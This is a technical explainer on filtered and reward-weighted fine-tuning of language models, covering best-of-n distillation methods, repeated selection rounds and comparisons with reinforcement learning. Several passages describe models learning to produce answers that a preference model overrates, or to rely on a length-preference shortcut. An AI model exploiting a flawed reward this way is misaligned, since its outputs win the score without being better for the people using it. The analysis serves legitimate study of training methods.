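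*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories, the form that applies to agents. But an agent's score can depend on luck as well as on its choices, and then the weighted loss favours risky choices. Suppose an agent starts out choosing equally between a safe method, which always scores 1, and a risky one, which scores 2 or −2 with equal probability. The risky method's average score is 0, and with β = 1 the best policy under KL-penalised reinforcement learning chooses it 27% of the time. With exponential weights, a lucky run gets a weight of 7.4 and an unlucky one 0.14, for an average of 3.8, while a safe run gets 2.7. The trained agent therefore chooses the risky method 58% of the time. Filtering with a threshold of 1.5 would be worse because it would keep only the lucky runs and teach the agent always to choose the risky method.

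### What a limited sample can reach

The targets assume unlimited samples, but only answers in the training set can be weighted. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) derive the same exponential target for diffusion models, which produce images or molecules by removing noise step by step. They warn that reward-weighted training may struggle to produce outputs that score higher than any in its data.

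They prefer methods that optimise the reward directly, such as PPO, when an accurate reward is available. When the reward has to be learned from data, they generally recommend methods that stay close to the pretrained model, including reward-weighted training, because these are less likely to produce outputs that the learned reward scores wrongly. If such an output is sampled anyway, it can still receive an enormous weight, as D did.

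A low temperature β also wastes data. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a large sample of n weighted answers is equivalent to about n × e^(−1/β²) equally weighted ones. That is 37% of n at β = 1 but only 1.8% at β = 0.5, where 1,000 weighted answers are equivalent to about 18 equally weighted ones.

### Subtracting a baseline

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt multiplies the answers' weights by the same factor. This factor cancels when the weights are rescaled, so the target for that prompt doesn't change. But the loss for each prompt is multiplied by Z, so prompts with high scores count for more in training.

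With β = 1, two answers to one prompt that score 5 and 6 have weights of 148 and 403. Two answers to another prompt that score 0 and 1 have weights of 1 and 2.7. Both pairs differ by one point, but the first prompt counts 148 times as much. A model with limited capacity and training time will mostly fit the first prompt, although preference-model scores may not be comparable between the two.

Advantage-weighted regression corrects for this by weighting each answer according to how much better it did than expected:

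w(y) = e^((r(y) − V(x))/β)

V(x) is an estimate of the average score for the prompt, and r − V is called the advantage. If V is 5.5 for the first prompt and 0.5 for the second, the two answers to each prompt get weights of 0.61 and 1.65.

Peng and colleagues derived this rule by seeking the policy that improves most on the one that produced the samples, subject to a limit on the KL divergence between them. In that derivation, β is the penalty per unit of divergence, though in practice they fixed it in advance. The algorithm alternates between two supervised steps, fitting V to the observed scores and then fitting the policy with the weighted loss. It also draws new samples from each updated policy and stores the old ones for reuse, which makes the procedure a form of reinforcement learning. On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure move, they found that the baseline improved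 results considerably over plain reward-weighted regression. We can't infer from those tasks how large the gain would be for language models.

A developer with several answers per prompt can use the answers' average score as V instead of training a separate network. Alternatively, the developer can rescale each prompt's weights to sum to 1. Each answer's weight then equals its probability of being selected by soft best-of-n with λ = β, so training on the weighted answers has the same average effect as training on one soft best-of-n winner per prompt.

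### How the choice of answers favours easy prompts

If a single threshold is used for all prompts, easy prompts dominate the training set. The table shows a hypothetical example with 250 easy, 250 medium and 250 hard prompts, and four sampled answers for each prompt. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 within every prompt.

| Prompts | Mean score | Answers above 1.5 | Share of exponential weight, β = 1 | Answers kept as best of 4 |
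|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 309 | 67% | 250 |
| Medium | 0 | 67 | 24% | 250 |
| Hard | −1 | 6 | 9% | 250 |

The threshold leaves almost no training examples for the hard prompts. Taking the best answer to each prompt balances the set, but the best answers to hard prompts then score 0.03 on average, well below the average unselected answer to an easy prompt. A developer can combine the two rules by taking the best answer to each prompt and dropping any that score below a low minimum. The zero point of preference-model scores is arbitrary, so a threshold is easier to set as a percentile of the observed scores than as a fixed number.

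Selecting answers by correctness produces the same imbalance. If a model solves three problems 90%, 50% and 5% of the time, eight attempts at each give on average 7.2, 4 and 0.4 correct answers. The easiest problem supplies 18 times as many training examples as the hardest. Keeping at most one correct answer per problem reduces that ratio to about 3.

### How many samples, whose samples, and how many passes

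With a fixed number of answers to sample, a developer can cover more prompts or choose from more answers to each prompt. For example, 16,000 answers can cover 4,000 prompts with four answers each, or 1,000 prompts with 16 each. If the developer keeps only the best answer to each prompt, the second data set has better answers but is a quarter of the size.

Stronger selection also puts more of the preference model's mistakes into the training data. The language model then learns to write the answers that the preference model overrates, and a developer who later finds the mistake can't fix it just by lowering n.

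The samples can come from a model other than the one being trained. The target is then the other model's policy multiplied by the weights, so the student moves towards the other model even if all the weights are equal. This helps when the other model is better at the task, but it can also erase the student's existing behaviour. In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small DeepSeek reasoning model on the reference solutions to 3,000 maths problems. Its average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks fell from 43.0% to 21.3%. Training on the model's own correct answers lowered accuracy only to 37.9%.

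The number of passes over the data matters because the training set may contain only one winning answer for a prompt. The loss is lowest when the model gives that answer all the probability, even if the target policy gives some to other answers. With more passes, the model therefore overshoots the target policy and moves towards memorising its examples. Lambert also warns that reusing every prompt from earlier supervised training can cause some overfitting. A developer can stop training when quality on held-out prompts stops improving, as long as something other than the preference model is used to judge quality.

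Any improvement after fine-tuning could come from the extra training rather than the selection. Lambert's companion code for the GSM8K maths problems checks for this by training one model on the answers that a preference model ranks highest and another on the same number of randomly chosen answers, then comparing how many problems each solves. If the first model doesn't solve more, either the preference model doesn't rank good answers above bad ones or the samples don't differ enough for selection to help.

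### Weighting compared with filtering

Most experiments that compare weighting with filtering don't use a preference model trained on pairwise choices. In an early one, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of existing text or code, rather than on samples from a starting model. They wanted the models to avoid toxic language, personal information or breaches of the Python style guide, and scored the data for these with a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal data and an automatic style checker, respectively.

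They compared several ways of using these scores:

- Filtering dropped documents with a low average score and repeated the rest, so that the total amount of training stayed the same.
- Reward-weighted regression gave each sentence or line of code an exponential weight.
- Advantage-weighted regression subtracted a baseline, which it estimated at every token.
- Conditional training kept all the text, marked each sentence or line as good or bad, and asked for good text when the model was in use.

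All the methods reduced unwanted content considerably. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Only filtering beat it on the score for unwanted content, and only on the code-style task, where filtering also beat both forms of weighting. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, because the filter judged whole documents while the weights applied to sentences or lines.

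Liu and colleagues tested a different kind of weighting on newer models in January 2026. Their method, Reward Informed Fine-Tuning (RIFT), gives wrong answers a negative weight, which is meant to make them less likely. A simple program checks the final answer and assigns a weight of 1 if it is correct and −0.2 if it isn't.

Putting a negative weight into the ordinary loss causes training to collapse. With a weight of −0.2, the loss for a wrong answer becomes 0.2 × ln π(y|x), which falls without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero, so training can keep lowering the loss by making an already unlikely answer even less likely. RIFT replaces this term with 0.2 × π(y|x), which can't fall below zero.

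Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem from each starting model and trained for three epochs (passes over the data). The table gives average percentage accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

| Starting model | Training problems | Before training | Filtered | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 22.5 | 25.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 29.0 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 29.5 | 42.4 | 44.3 |
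| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 22.5 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NuminaMath | 29.0 | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NuminaMath | 29.5 | 39.0 | 42.9 |

RIFT did better every time, usually by two to four points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to mixed problems, those with both right and wrong answers among the eight samples, because the model can learn from the contrast. The largest gain, 11.4 points, came where 85% of problems were mixed. But Qwen3-1.7B on NuminaMath gained only 3.9 points with 87% mixed, so the share of mixed problems can't fully explain the gains.

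Filtered fine-tuning also used a learning rate five times as high as RIFT's, and a high learning rate can damage a model that already performs well. Liu and colleagues tested weights of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 on wrong answers and found little difference, with averages of 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2%. They didn't include a weight of zero in that comparison, which would be filtering at RIFT's learning rate and would show how much the wrong answers contribute.

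The negative term, 0.2 × π(y|x), may also have little effect as written, because its effect on the model's weights is proportional to π(y|x), the probability of the entire answer. For an answer of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, that probability is less than one in a billion. The term can matter only if the training code applies it to single tokens or to some average over them.

In a test closer to ordinary preference training, Liu and colleagues used RIFT to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers. The model averaged 33.2% on three benchmarks, compared with 31.4% for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They did not report results for a filtered version, so the test doesn't show whether weighting beats filtering when the scores are noisy.

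### One round in a recent robotics model

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a July report by Tencent researchers on a model for robots, describes a current use of filtered fine-tuning. The round comes between two stages of reinforcement learning:

1. The first stage of reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason through problems about space, movement and actions.
2. The reinforcement-trained model writes four chains of reasoning for each question in a large pool.
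3. Filters keep about one million of these examples.
4. The developers return to the pretrained model and fine-tune it on these examples, together with questions answered without written reasoning.
5. A second stage of reinforcement learning starts from the result.

The developers select answers without a learned preference model. An answer must first pass an automatic check against the reference, with a separate threshold for each kind of task. A language model then rejects reasoning that is incoherent, repetitive or not based on the image. The developers also favour questions on which the surviving samples agree, because agreement suggests that a correct answer wasn't a lucky guess.

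Favouring agreement can tilt the data towards easy questions. If all four samples had to be right, a question the model gets right 90% of the time would pass 66% of the time, while one it gets right half the time would pass 6% of the time.

The developers say they restart from the pretrained model because training the reinforcement-trained one further would carry over its narrow range of outputs. One round was enough for their purposes. The report's benchmark scores are for the finished model, after the second stage of reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much the fine-tuning round contributed.

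### Selecting steps within an agent's trajectory

When an agent fails a long run, filtering drops the whole run, including the steps done well. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, instead give each step its own weight. They keep every step of a successful run. For a failed run, they use Claude 4 Sonnet to label each step good, unnecessary or harmful, and give harmful steps a weight of 0. The model still reads the harmful steps during training, so it can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

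Slinko and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs by a stronger teacher model. The runs came from SWE-smith, a collection of bug-fixing attempts by a software agent, 61% of which had failed. Software tests determined which runs were successful, so the selector combined these tests with a prompted language model, again without a learned preference model. The researchers then measured how many problems the trained model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults.

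| Training data | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| Failed runs only, every step | 28.5 |
| Successful and failed runs, every step | 28.5 |
| Successful runs only (filtered) | 30.9 |
| Successful runs, and failed runs without harmful steps | 32.2 |
| Successful and failed runs, both without harmful steps | 29.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the teacher. Even training only on the teacher's failures raised the score from 7.0% to 28.5%, and choosing the runs or steps carefully added at most 3.7 points more. The experiment shows how selection helps when a model copies a stronger one. The benefit might differ for a model learning from its own attempts.

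Step selection improved on filtering by only 1.3 points. Slinko and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points, but also found that two models trained with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. They repeated the training on failed runs alone, three times with every step and twice without the harmful ones. Leaving out the harmful steps gave a similar gain of 1.1 points.

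The critic was not very accurate. On 444 human-labelled steps, it found 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it flagged were actually harmful. About 40% of the steps it removes may therefore be harmless. That could explain why also removing steps from the successful runs reduced the result to 29.4%, since tests had already shown that those runs ended in a working fix.

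## Training a model to imitate best-of-n, and repeating the round

A language model that imitated best-of-16 perfectly would give equally good answers from a single sample, and the developer would have to train it only once. Sampling 16 answers to each of 50,000 prompts for the training data takes 800,000 generations. In deployment, best-of-16 uses 15 extra generations per question, so it reaches the same total after about 53,000 questions.

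### Why training on the winners isn't enough

The obvious method is to fine-tune the model on the winning samples. With unlimited data, this would reproduce the best-of-n policy exactly, but it worked poorly in small experiments. Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement over the starting model. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) found that this method could not combine high scores with a low KL divergence.

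One likely reason is that a winning answer carries little information about why it won. The KL divergence of best-of-8 from ordinary sampling is 1.2 nats, which is how much evidence a single winner gives, on average, that it came from best-of-8 and not from an ordinary draw. If each token of a 200-token answer involves about 1 nat of random choice, the answer contains about 200 nats of detail, nearly all of it irrelevant to the win. The ordinary loss trains the model to copy all of it. The irrelevant detail averages out only when the model trains on winners from a great many prompts.

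### BoNBoN: training on winners and losers

Gui and colleagues get more out of each batch by also using its worst answer. Their method, BoNBoN, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the best, w, and the worst, l. For each pair, it measures how far training has moved the winner relative to the loser:

shift = ln(π(w|x) / ρ(w|x)) − ln(π(l|x) / ρ(l|x))

If π were the best-of-n policy, the shift would average

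T = (n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

T is 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and 18.15 for n = 8. It grows quickly because the worst answer in a large batch would almost never win another batch of that size. BoNBoN minimises

loss = −α × ln π(w|x) + (1 − α) × (shift − T)²

The second term doesn't work well alone. At n = 8, the model can satisfy it by raising the winner's log-probability by 1 and lowering the loser's by 17.15, or by lowering the winner's by 5 and the loser's by 23.15. In the second case, probability moves to answers outside the pair, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to move to very long ones. The first term prevents this by keeping the winner likely. Gui and colleagues set α to 0.005, which made the two terms contribute about equally.

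The second term aims only approximately at the best-of-n policy, although Gui and colleagues say that both terms aim at it. It pushes every pair towards the average shift, but under best-of-n the shift varies from pair to pair. At n = 2, the policy that minimizes the second term multiplies the probability at quantile u by an amount proportional to e^(2u), whereas best-of-2 multiplies it by 2u. The difference is small in this case, with a proxy win rate of 65.7% for that policy and 66.7% for best-of-2.

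The BoNBoN paper tested the method on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness and summaries of Reddit posts. It compared BoNBoN with DPO and with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss. In the dialogue examples it reports, the BoNBoN model trained with n = 8 beat the starting model about 85% of the time, close to the 88.9% that the formula gives for best-of-8 itself, and its answers stayed near their original length. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates only by changing the model much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average length. Both did worse than BoNBoN even when trained on the same best and worst answers.

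The same preference model labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so these are proxy win rates, and people might have judged the longer answers differently. Staying close to the starting model also preserves its faults. When asked whether the world is flat or round, the starting model replied that people mostly view it as flat, and the BoNBoN model's reply still began by calling the world flat "to a great extent".

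### Variational best-of-n

Training on winners minimises KL(best-of-n, π), so it needs samples from best-of-n. Amini and colleagues reverse the two policies and minimise KL(π, best-of-n), which needs samples only from the policy in training. Apart from a correction for repeated answers, this means maximising

(n − 1) × (average of ln F(y)) − KL(π, ρ)

where F(y) is again the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. The result is reinforcement learning with ln F(y) as the reward and a KL penalty of β = 1/(n − 1), and Amini and colleagues train it with PPO.

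An answer at the 10th percentile earns a reward of −2.3, one at the median −0.7 and one at the 99th percentile −0.01. Moving from the 10th percentile to the median raises the reward more than twice as much as moving from the median to the 99th. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, point out that best-of-n encourages a model to avoid bad answers more than to find excellent ones.

Raising n requires no extra samples because it only weakens the penalty. The developer must still estimate F by scoring a set of samples from the starting model for each prompt. In a test on 5,000 prompts, estimates from 250 samples were statistically indistinguishable from those based on 600. Even 32 samples, which took ten minutes on one GPU, gave competitive results after training.

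In the first experiment, a GPT-2 model wrote film reviews and a classifier scored how positive they were. Amini and colleagues ran each method at several strengths and identified the runs on the Pareto front, which are those that no other run did better than at an equal or lower KL divergence. The table gives each training method's share of those runs.

| Measure of success | Variational best-of-n | DPO | PPO | BoNBoN |
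|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 50% | 42% | 4% | 4% |
| Average score | 50% | 10% | 33% | 7% |

Best-of-n itself did better than all four. The shares depend partly on how many settings each method had, but BoNBoN clearly did worse here than in its original paper, so the ranking of these methods may change with the task.

The second experiment used summaries from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, n = 100, and a larger preference model as the judge. Variational best-of-n beat ordinary PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1. PPO was tested with only one penalty setting, so tuning it might have narrowed the gap. For one post that Amini and colleagues print, the judge scored the starting model's summary at 3.08, PPO's at 4.59, variational best-of-n's at 6.79 and best-of-100's at 9.18. Variational best-of-n thus achieved about 60% of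 best-of-100's gain over the starting model.

### BOND

Each direction of the divergence has a weakness. Minimising KL(best-of-n, π) can spread the policy over too many answers, and minimising KL(π, best-of-n) can collapse it onto too few. BOND, short for best-of-n distillation, combines them:

loss = (1 − b) × KL(best-of-n, π) + b × KL(π, best-of-n)

In a summarisation test with b = 0.5, the policy came close to best-of-n by both measures. Its answers ranked about as high as those from training with the second term alone, and higher than those from training with the first term alone, which is fine-tuning on winners.

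The practical version, J-BOND, imitates best-of-2 of an anchor, a copy of the model that trails behind it. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw two answers from the anchor and one from the model in training, and score all three.
2. Train the model on the better of the anchor's two answers.
3. Give the model's own answer a reward of −ln 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both of the anchor's, and 0 otherwise. Subtract a penalty for moving away from the anchor, and update the model by reinforcement learning.
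4. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way towards the model's, for example 2%.

The reward in the third step is a crude estimate of ln F. An answer of median quality scores below both of the anchor's answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −2.77/4, or −0.69, which equals ln 0.5. At the 10th percentile, the average reward is −2.2, while ln F is −2.3.

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, on a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters. At each KL divergence, J-BOND scored higher than REINFORCE did with any of four penalty strengths. The table gives percentage accuracy on four benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

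| Method | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 26.6 | 45.4 | 26.8 | 53.3 |
| J-BOND | 31.2 | 54.2 | 28.0 | 54.1 |

When a Gemini model compared each method's answers with those of three Mistral models, J-BOND's average rating was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than REINFORCE's, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. Sessa and colleagues call the improvements significant, but they report the best checkpoint for each method and give no margins of error.

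### How repeated rounds add up

Because the anchor keeps moving, J-BOND repeatedly applies best-of-2. If one answer scores no higher than y with probability F(y), the best of n answers does so with probability F(y)^n. If a model imitates this perfectly and the next n answers are drawn from it, the probability becomes (F(y)^n)^n, or F(y)^(n²). After k rounds with the same preference model, it is F(y)^(n^k). So k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^k, and three rounds of best-of-8, for example, are equivalent to one round of best-of-512.

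The table shows this for n = 8. The last column uses the imaginary preference model from earlier, which always ranks one bad answer in 1,000 first.

| Rounds | Equivalent n | Proxy win rate over the starting model | KL divergence (nats) | Winners that are misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 512 | 99.8% | 5.24 | 40% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 99.98% | 7.32 | 98% |

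Three rounds draw only 24 answers per prompt, so selection this strong takes little compute. It is also easy to overlook, because a developer who compares each new model with the previous one sees a change of only 1.2 nats every round.

With each round, the outputs that the preference model scores become less like its training data, unless the developer retrains it between rounds on new comparisons.

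Training imitates best-of-n imperfectly, so the equivalent n after several rounds is uncertain, but the results for BOND fit the pattern. When Sessa and colleagues repeated rounds of n = 2 or n = 4, the average score kept rising after single-round training with n = 4, 8 or 16 had levelled off. The repeated rounds also followed essentially the same curve of score against KL divergence.

In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved that repeating the round endlessly leads to a policy that gives only the top-scoring answers. They also studied rounds that pull the policy back towards the starting model. In one scheme, the next policy is proportional to the best-of-2 probabilities raised to a power a, times the starting model's probabilities raised to the power 1 − a. With continuous scores and a = 0.4, the policy settles at the equivalent of best-of-3. At a = 0.5, the equivalent n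 rises by 0.5 each round without limit, and when a is above 0.5, n grows exponentially. With a finite set of answers, as in their proof, the policy does eventually settle, but by then it may give almost only the top answers.

Pulling the policy back therefore limits selection only if the pull is strong enough. J-BOND measures its penalties from the moving anchor, so they slow the drift from the starting model but don't cap it, and the developer has to decide when to stop. Yang and colleagues' algorithm, WIND, aims at nearly the same end point as repeated best-of-n. They report that it needs less sampling and computation than J-BOND and performs as well or better.

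### RAFT and ReST

Before these methods, developers repeatedly fine-tuned models on the highest-scoring answers. Dong and colleagues introduced one version, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), in 2023. An iteration might draw 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, or 65,536 in all, and fine-tune the current model on the best answer to each prompt. The next iteration samples from the updated model. If each iteration imitated best-of-32 perfectly, two would amount to best-of-1,024, with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the original model.

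Reinforced self-training (ReST), which Google DeepMind researchers published the same year, needs less sampling. It draws one large set of outputs, fine-tunes on those above a threshold, then raises the threshold and fine-tunes again on the same set. It draws new outputs from the improved model only after several such steps. Raising the threshold on an existing set doesn't compound as repeated sampling does. If the final threshold keeps the top 1% of outputs, the target is still the top 1% of the earlier model's outputs, with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from that model.

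### Llama 2

Meta used repeated filtered fine-tuning on a much larger scale for the chat version of Llama 2, released in July 2023. It trained five successive versions, V1 to V5. For each version, Meta sampled several answers per prompt from the latest 70-billion-parameter model, used its newest preference model to pick the best one, and fine-tuned on the selected answers. It also trained the smaller Llama 2 chat models on these answers.

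Between versions, people compared outputs from the latest model, and Meta retrained its preference models on the results. Meta eventually collected over 1.4 million comparisons and trained separate preference models for helpfulness and safety. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model agreed with people on 80.7% of pairs when one answer was significantly better but only 54.7% when the difference was negligible, so its choice among several similar answers is close to random.

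Until V4, Meta used only filtered fine-tuning. After that, it took the fine-tuned model, trained it further with PPO, and then sampled again.

Up to V3, the developers trained each version only on samples from the version just before it. The model improved overall but lost some abilities, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. For later versions, they added the top-scoring samples from all previous rounds to the training data. They say this improved the model considerably and fixed the problem, but they published no figures.

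The researchers didn't establish why the model had forgotten how to rhyme. The preference model may have given little credit for rhyme, so that selection did nothing to preserve it. If 95% of an ability survived each round, about 86% would be left after three. Adding winners from earlier rounds to the training data would reintroduce examples of rhyme.

The best sampling temperature also changed between rounds. When the developers drew between 10 and 100 answers from a later Llama 2 model, the top answer scored highest at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. They concluded that the temperature needs adjusting as training progresses.

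### Practice since Llama 2

Meta kept the procedure for Llama 3 in 2024, running six rounds and typically sampling 10 to 30 answers per prompt, but followed the fine-tuning in each round with DPO instead of PPO. Of the three methods designed to imitate best-of-n, BOND has been used in a major release. Google's March 2025 technical report on Gemma 3 describes a reinforcement learning phase based on improved versions of BOND and of two methods that average the weights of several models. BoNBoN and variational best-of-n appear to have remained research methods.

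For reasoning models, developers have used filtered fine-tuning between stages of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this for its R1 model in January 2025. It sampled solutions from a model partway through reinforcement learning, kept about 600,000 with correct answers, and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. It then fine-tuned the original base model on this set and ran reinforcement learning again. Tencent used the same order for its 2026 robotics model. Because these rounds rely largely on checked answers, repeating them is less likely to amplify a preference model's mistakes.

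*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) instead describes keeping best-of-n in deployment and training the model to supply good candidates for it. Suppose one approach solves 60% of problems and a second solves a different 30%. A model that always uses the first is right 60% of the time, however many answers it draws. A model that picks between the two at random for each answer is right only 45% of the time with one draw, but 84% of the time with four draws and a perfect selector. Training for best-of-n therefore favours more varied answers as n grows.

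Imitating best-of-n can reduce that variety. It also compounds with any later selection, so running best-of-8 on a model that already imitates best-of-8 is in effect running best-of-64 on the original model.

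## How the training update differs from reinforcement learning

Filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both sample answers, score them and adjust the model's weights. If good answers earn a reward of 1 and bad ones 0, both methods make the same first adjustment on average, but their later adjustments differ.

### The first update

Let ∇ ln π(y|x) stand for the change in the weights that raises the log-probability of answer y fastest. Filtered fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction

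average over samples y from ρ of w(y) × ∇ ln π(y|x)

where ρ is the starting model and w is 1 for a selected answer and 0 for any other. REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, follows the policy gradient, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest:

average over samples y from π of r(y) × ∇ ln π(y|x)

Before the first update, π and ρ are the same model. If r is also 1 for selected answers and 0 for the rest, the two expressions are identical.

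In the earlier example of four answers, suppose C and D are right and A and B are wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and that its probability is proportional to e raised to that number.

| Answer | Reward | Start | First change in logit, both methods | End of filtered fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning at 90% right |
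|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C | 1 | 0.15 | +0.12 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | +0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Filtered fine-tuning lowers A and B although it never trains on them, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline from the reward, so bad answers count as negative. Subtracting it doesn't change the average update, because ∇ ln π(y|x) averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and training adjusts only the log-odds of a right answer. Without a baseline, a right sample moves the log-odds by 0.8 and a wrong one doesn't move them, so the average update is 0.16. With a baseline of 0.2, a right sample moves them by 0.64 and a wrong one by 0.04, and the average is still 0.16.

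In this case, the baseline lowers the standard deviation of a single sample's contribution from 0.32 to 0.24, but it doesn't always help. If the model is already right 90% of the time, a baseline of 0.9 raises the standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.24.

### Old samples and fresh ones

After the first update, filtered fine-tuning keeps training on answers from ρ, while reinforcement learning draws new ones from π. In the table, the stored data always contain three C answers for every D, so filtered fine-tuning ends with the same ratio. In reinforcement learning, C gains probability faster than D, so it appears more often in the next batch, which makes it gain even faster. By the time 90% of the answers are right, C is 23 times as common as D, and D is slightly rarer than at the start, although it is also a right answer.

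The last column assumes exact gradients and no KL penalty. Without a penalty, any split between C and D earns the same reward, so training doesn't move the policy back towards their original ratio. A penalty would, because the best penalised policy multiplies both original probabilities by the same factor.

The stored samples still provide a guarantee. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that x is never less than 1 + ln x. Applying this to the ratio π/ρ gives

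average reward of π ≥ average over samples from ρ of r × (1 + ln(π/ρ))

With a 0-or-1 reward, the right-hand side is the filtered fine-tuning objective plus a constant. The two sides are equal when π = ρ, so if training raises the right-hand side above its starting value, the true average reward must also have risen. This holds for the reward that the filter uses, which may be a poor proxy, and it assumes enough samples to estimate the average.

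The bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from ρ. In the example, every answer is right by the end of filtered fine-tuning, but the bound guarantees only 52%. A policy that always answers C is also right every time, but its bound is minus infinity because it never answers D.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives a tighter bound by inserting a third policy, q, between π and ρ. It multiplies the weight of each stored answer by q/ρ and applies the inequality to π/q instead of π/ρ. If q is a recent copy of π, π/q stays near 1 and the bound stays nearly exact. If q is the current policy, the update becomes the policy gradient, estimated from old samples. In the example, once 90% of answers are right, each stored C would count 5.8 times and each stored D 0.74 times.

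These weights are hard to use on long answers because the ratio for an answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the answer's weight is about 17,000. Qin and Springenberg's method therefore clips the weights, and *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists the clipping settings as 0.2 and 1.8. Clipping keeps any single answer from dominating the update, but the update is then no longer the exact policy gradient.

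### What low-scoring answers contribute

Discarding bad answers affects only the variance of the gradient estimate when the samples are fresh, but it also affects which policy training produces when the samples are stored. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that subtracting a positive baseline from the rewards of stored samples pushes the policy away from the one that generated them.

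In the four-answer example, subtracting 0.2 from every stored reward gives A and B a weight of −0.2 and C and D a weight of 0.8. The first update is the same as before, and every later update repeats it, changing the logits by −0.10, −0.06, +0.12 and +0.04 however rare A and B have become. The logits never settle, and C's probability approaches 1. With fresh samples, a wrong answer is drawn less often as it becomes less likely, so the updates lower its logit by less and less.

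In a real model, this endless pressure can damage the weights that the good answers depend on. Removing the bad answers avoids the problem, but Le Roux and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The policy stays closer to the one that produced the data, so it can improve less before new samples are needed. The computation used to generate the bad answers is also wasted, and on hard problems most answers are bad.

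TOPR keeps the wrong answers but multiplies each one's weight by π/ρ, its current probability divided by its original probability, up to a maximum of 1. A wrong answer whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore counts a tenth as much as it did at first. Right answers keep their full weight, as in filtered fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues addressed the same instability in RIFT by giving wrong answers a loss with a lower bound. PPO limits the instability by clipping. Under the usual clipping rule with a 20% limit, an update stops pushing a bad sample down once its probability ratio drops below 0.8, and lowering its probability further requires new samples.

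Filtering for high-reward samples can also remove the cases that would expose a shortcut. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on training language models to judge answers, compares a policy that judges correctly with one that follows a simple rule and fails only on some fraction of cases. If the filter keeps few of those cases, the two policies perform nearly the same on the training data.

Suppose a judging model favors longer answers, and the longer answer is the wrong choice in 5% of cases. The model judges those cases correctly 2% of the time and the others 90% of the time. If filtering keeps only correct judgments, those cases make up just 0.12% of the training set, and a set of 1,000 examples has a 31% chance of containing none. In reinforcement learning, they still make up 5% of cases, and the model receives a reward of 0 when it chooses the longer answer in them. Those zero rewards help only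 if the update can use low scores or the model sometimes judges such a case correctly.

### How GRPO reweights prompts

GRPO subtracts a baseline and then also divides by the spread of the scores. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, write an answer's advantage as

(score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two answers in a group of eight are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, note that subtracting the mean introduces a bias, because each answer's own score is part of the mean. On its own, this bias only shrinks the average update by 1/n, where n is the group size, or by an eighth for groups of eight.

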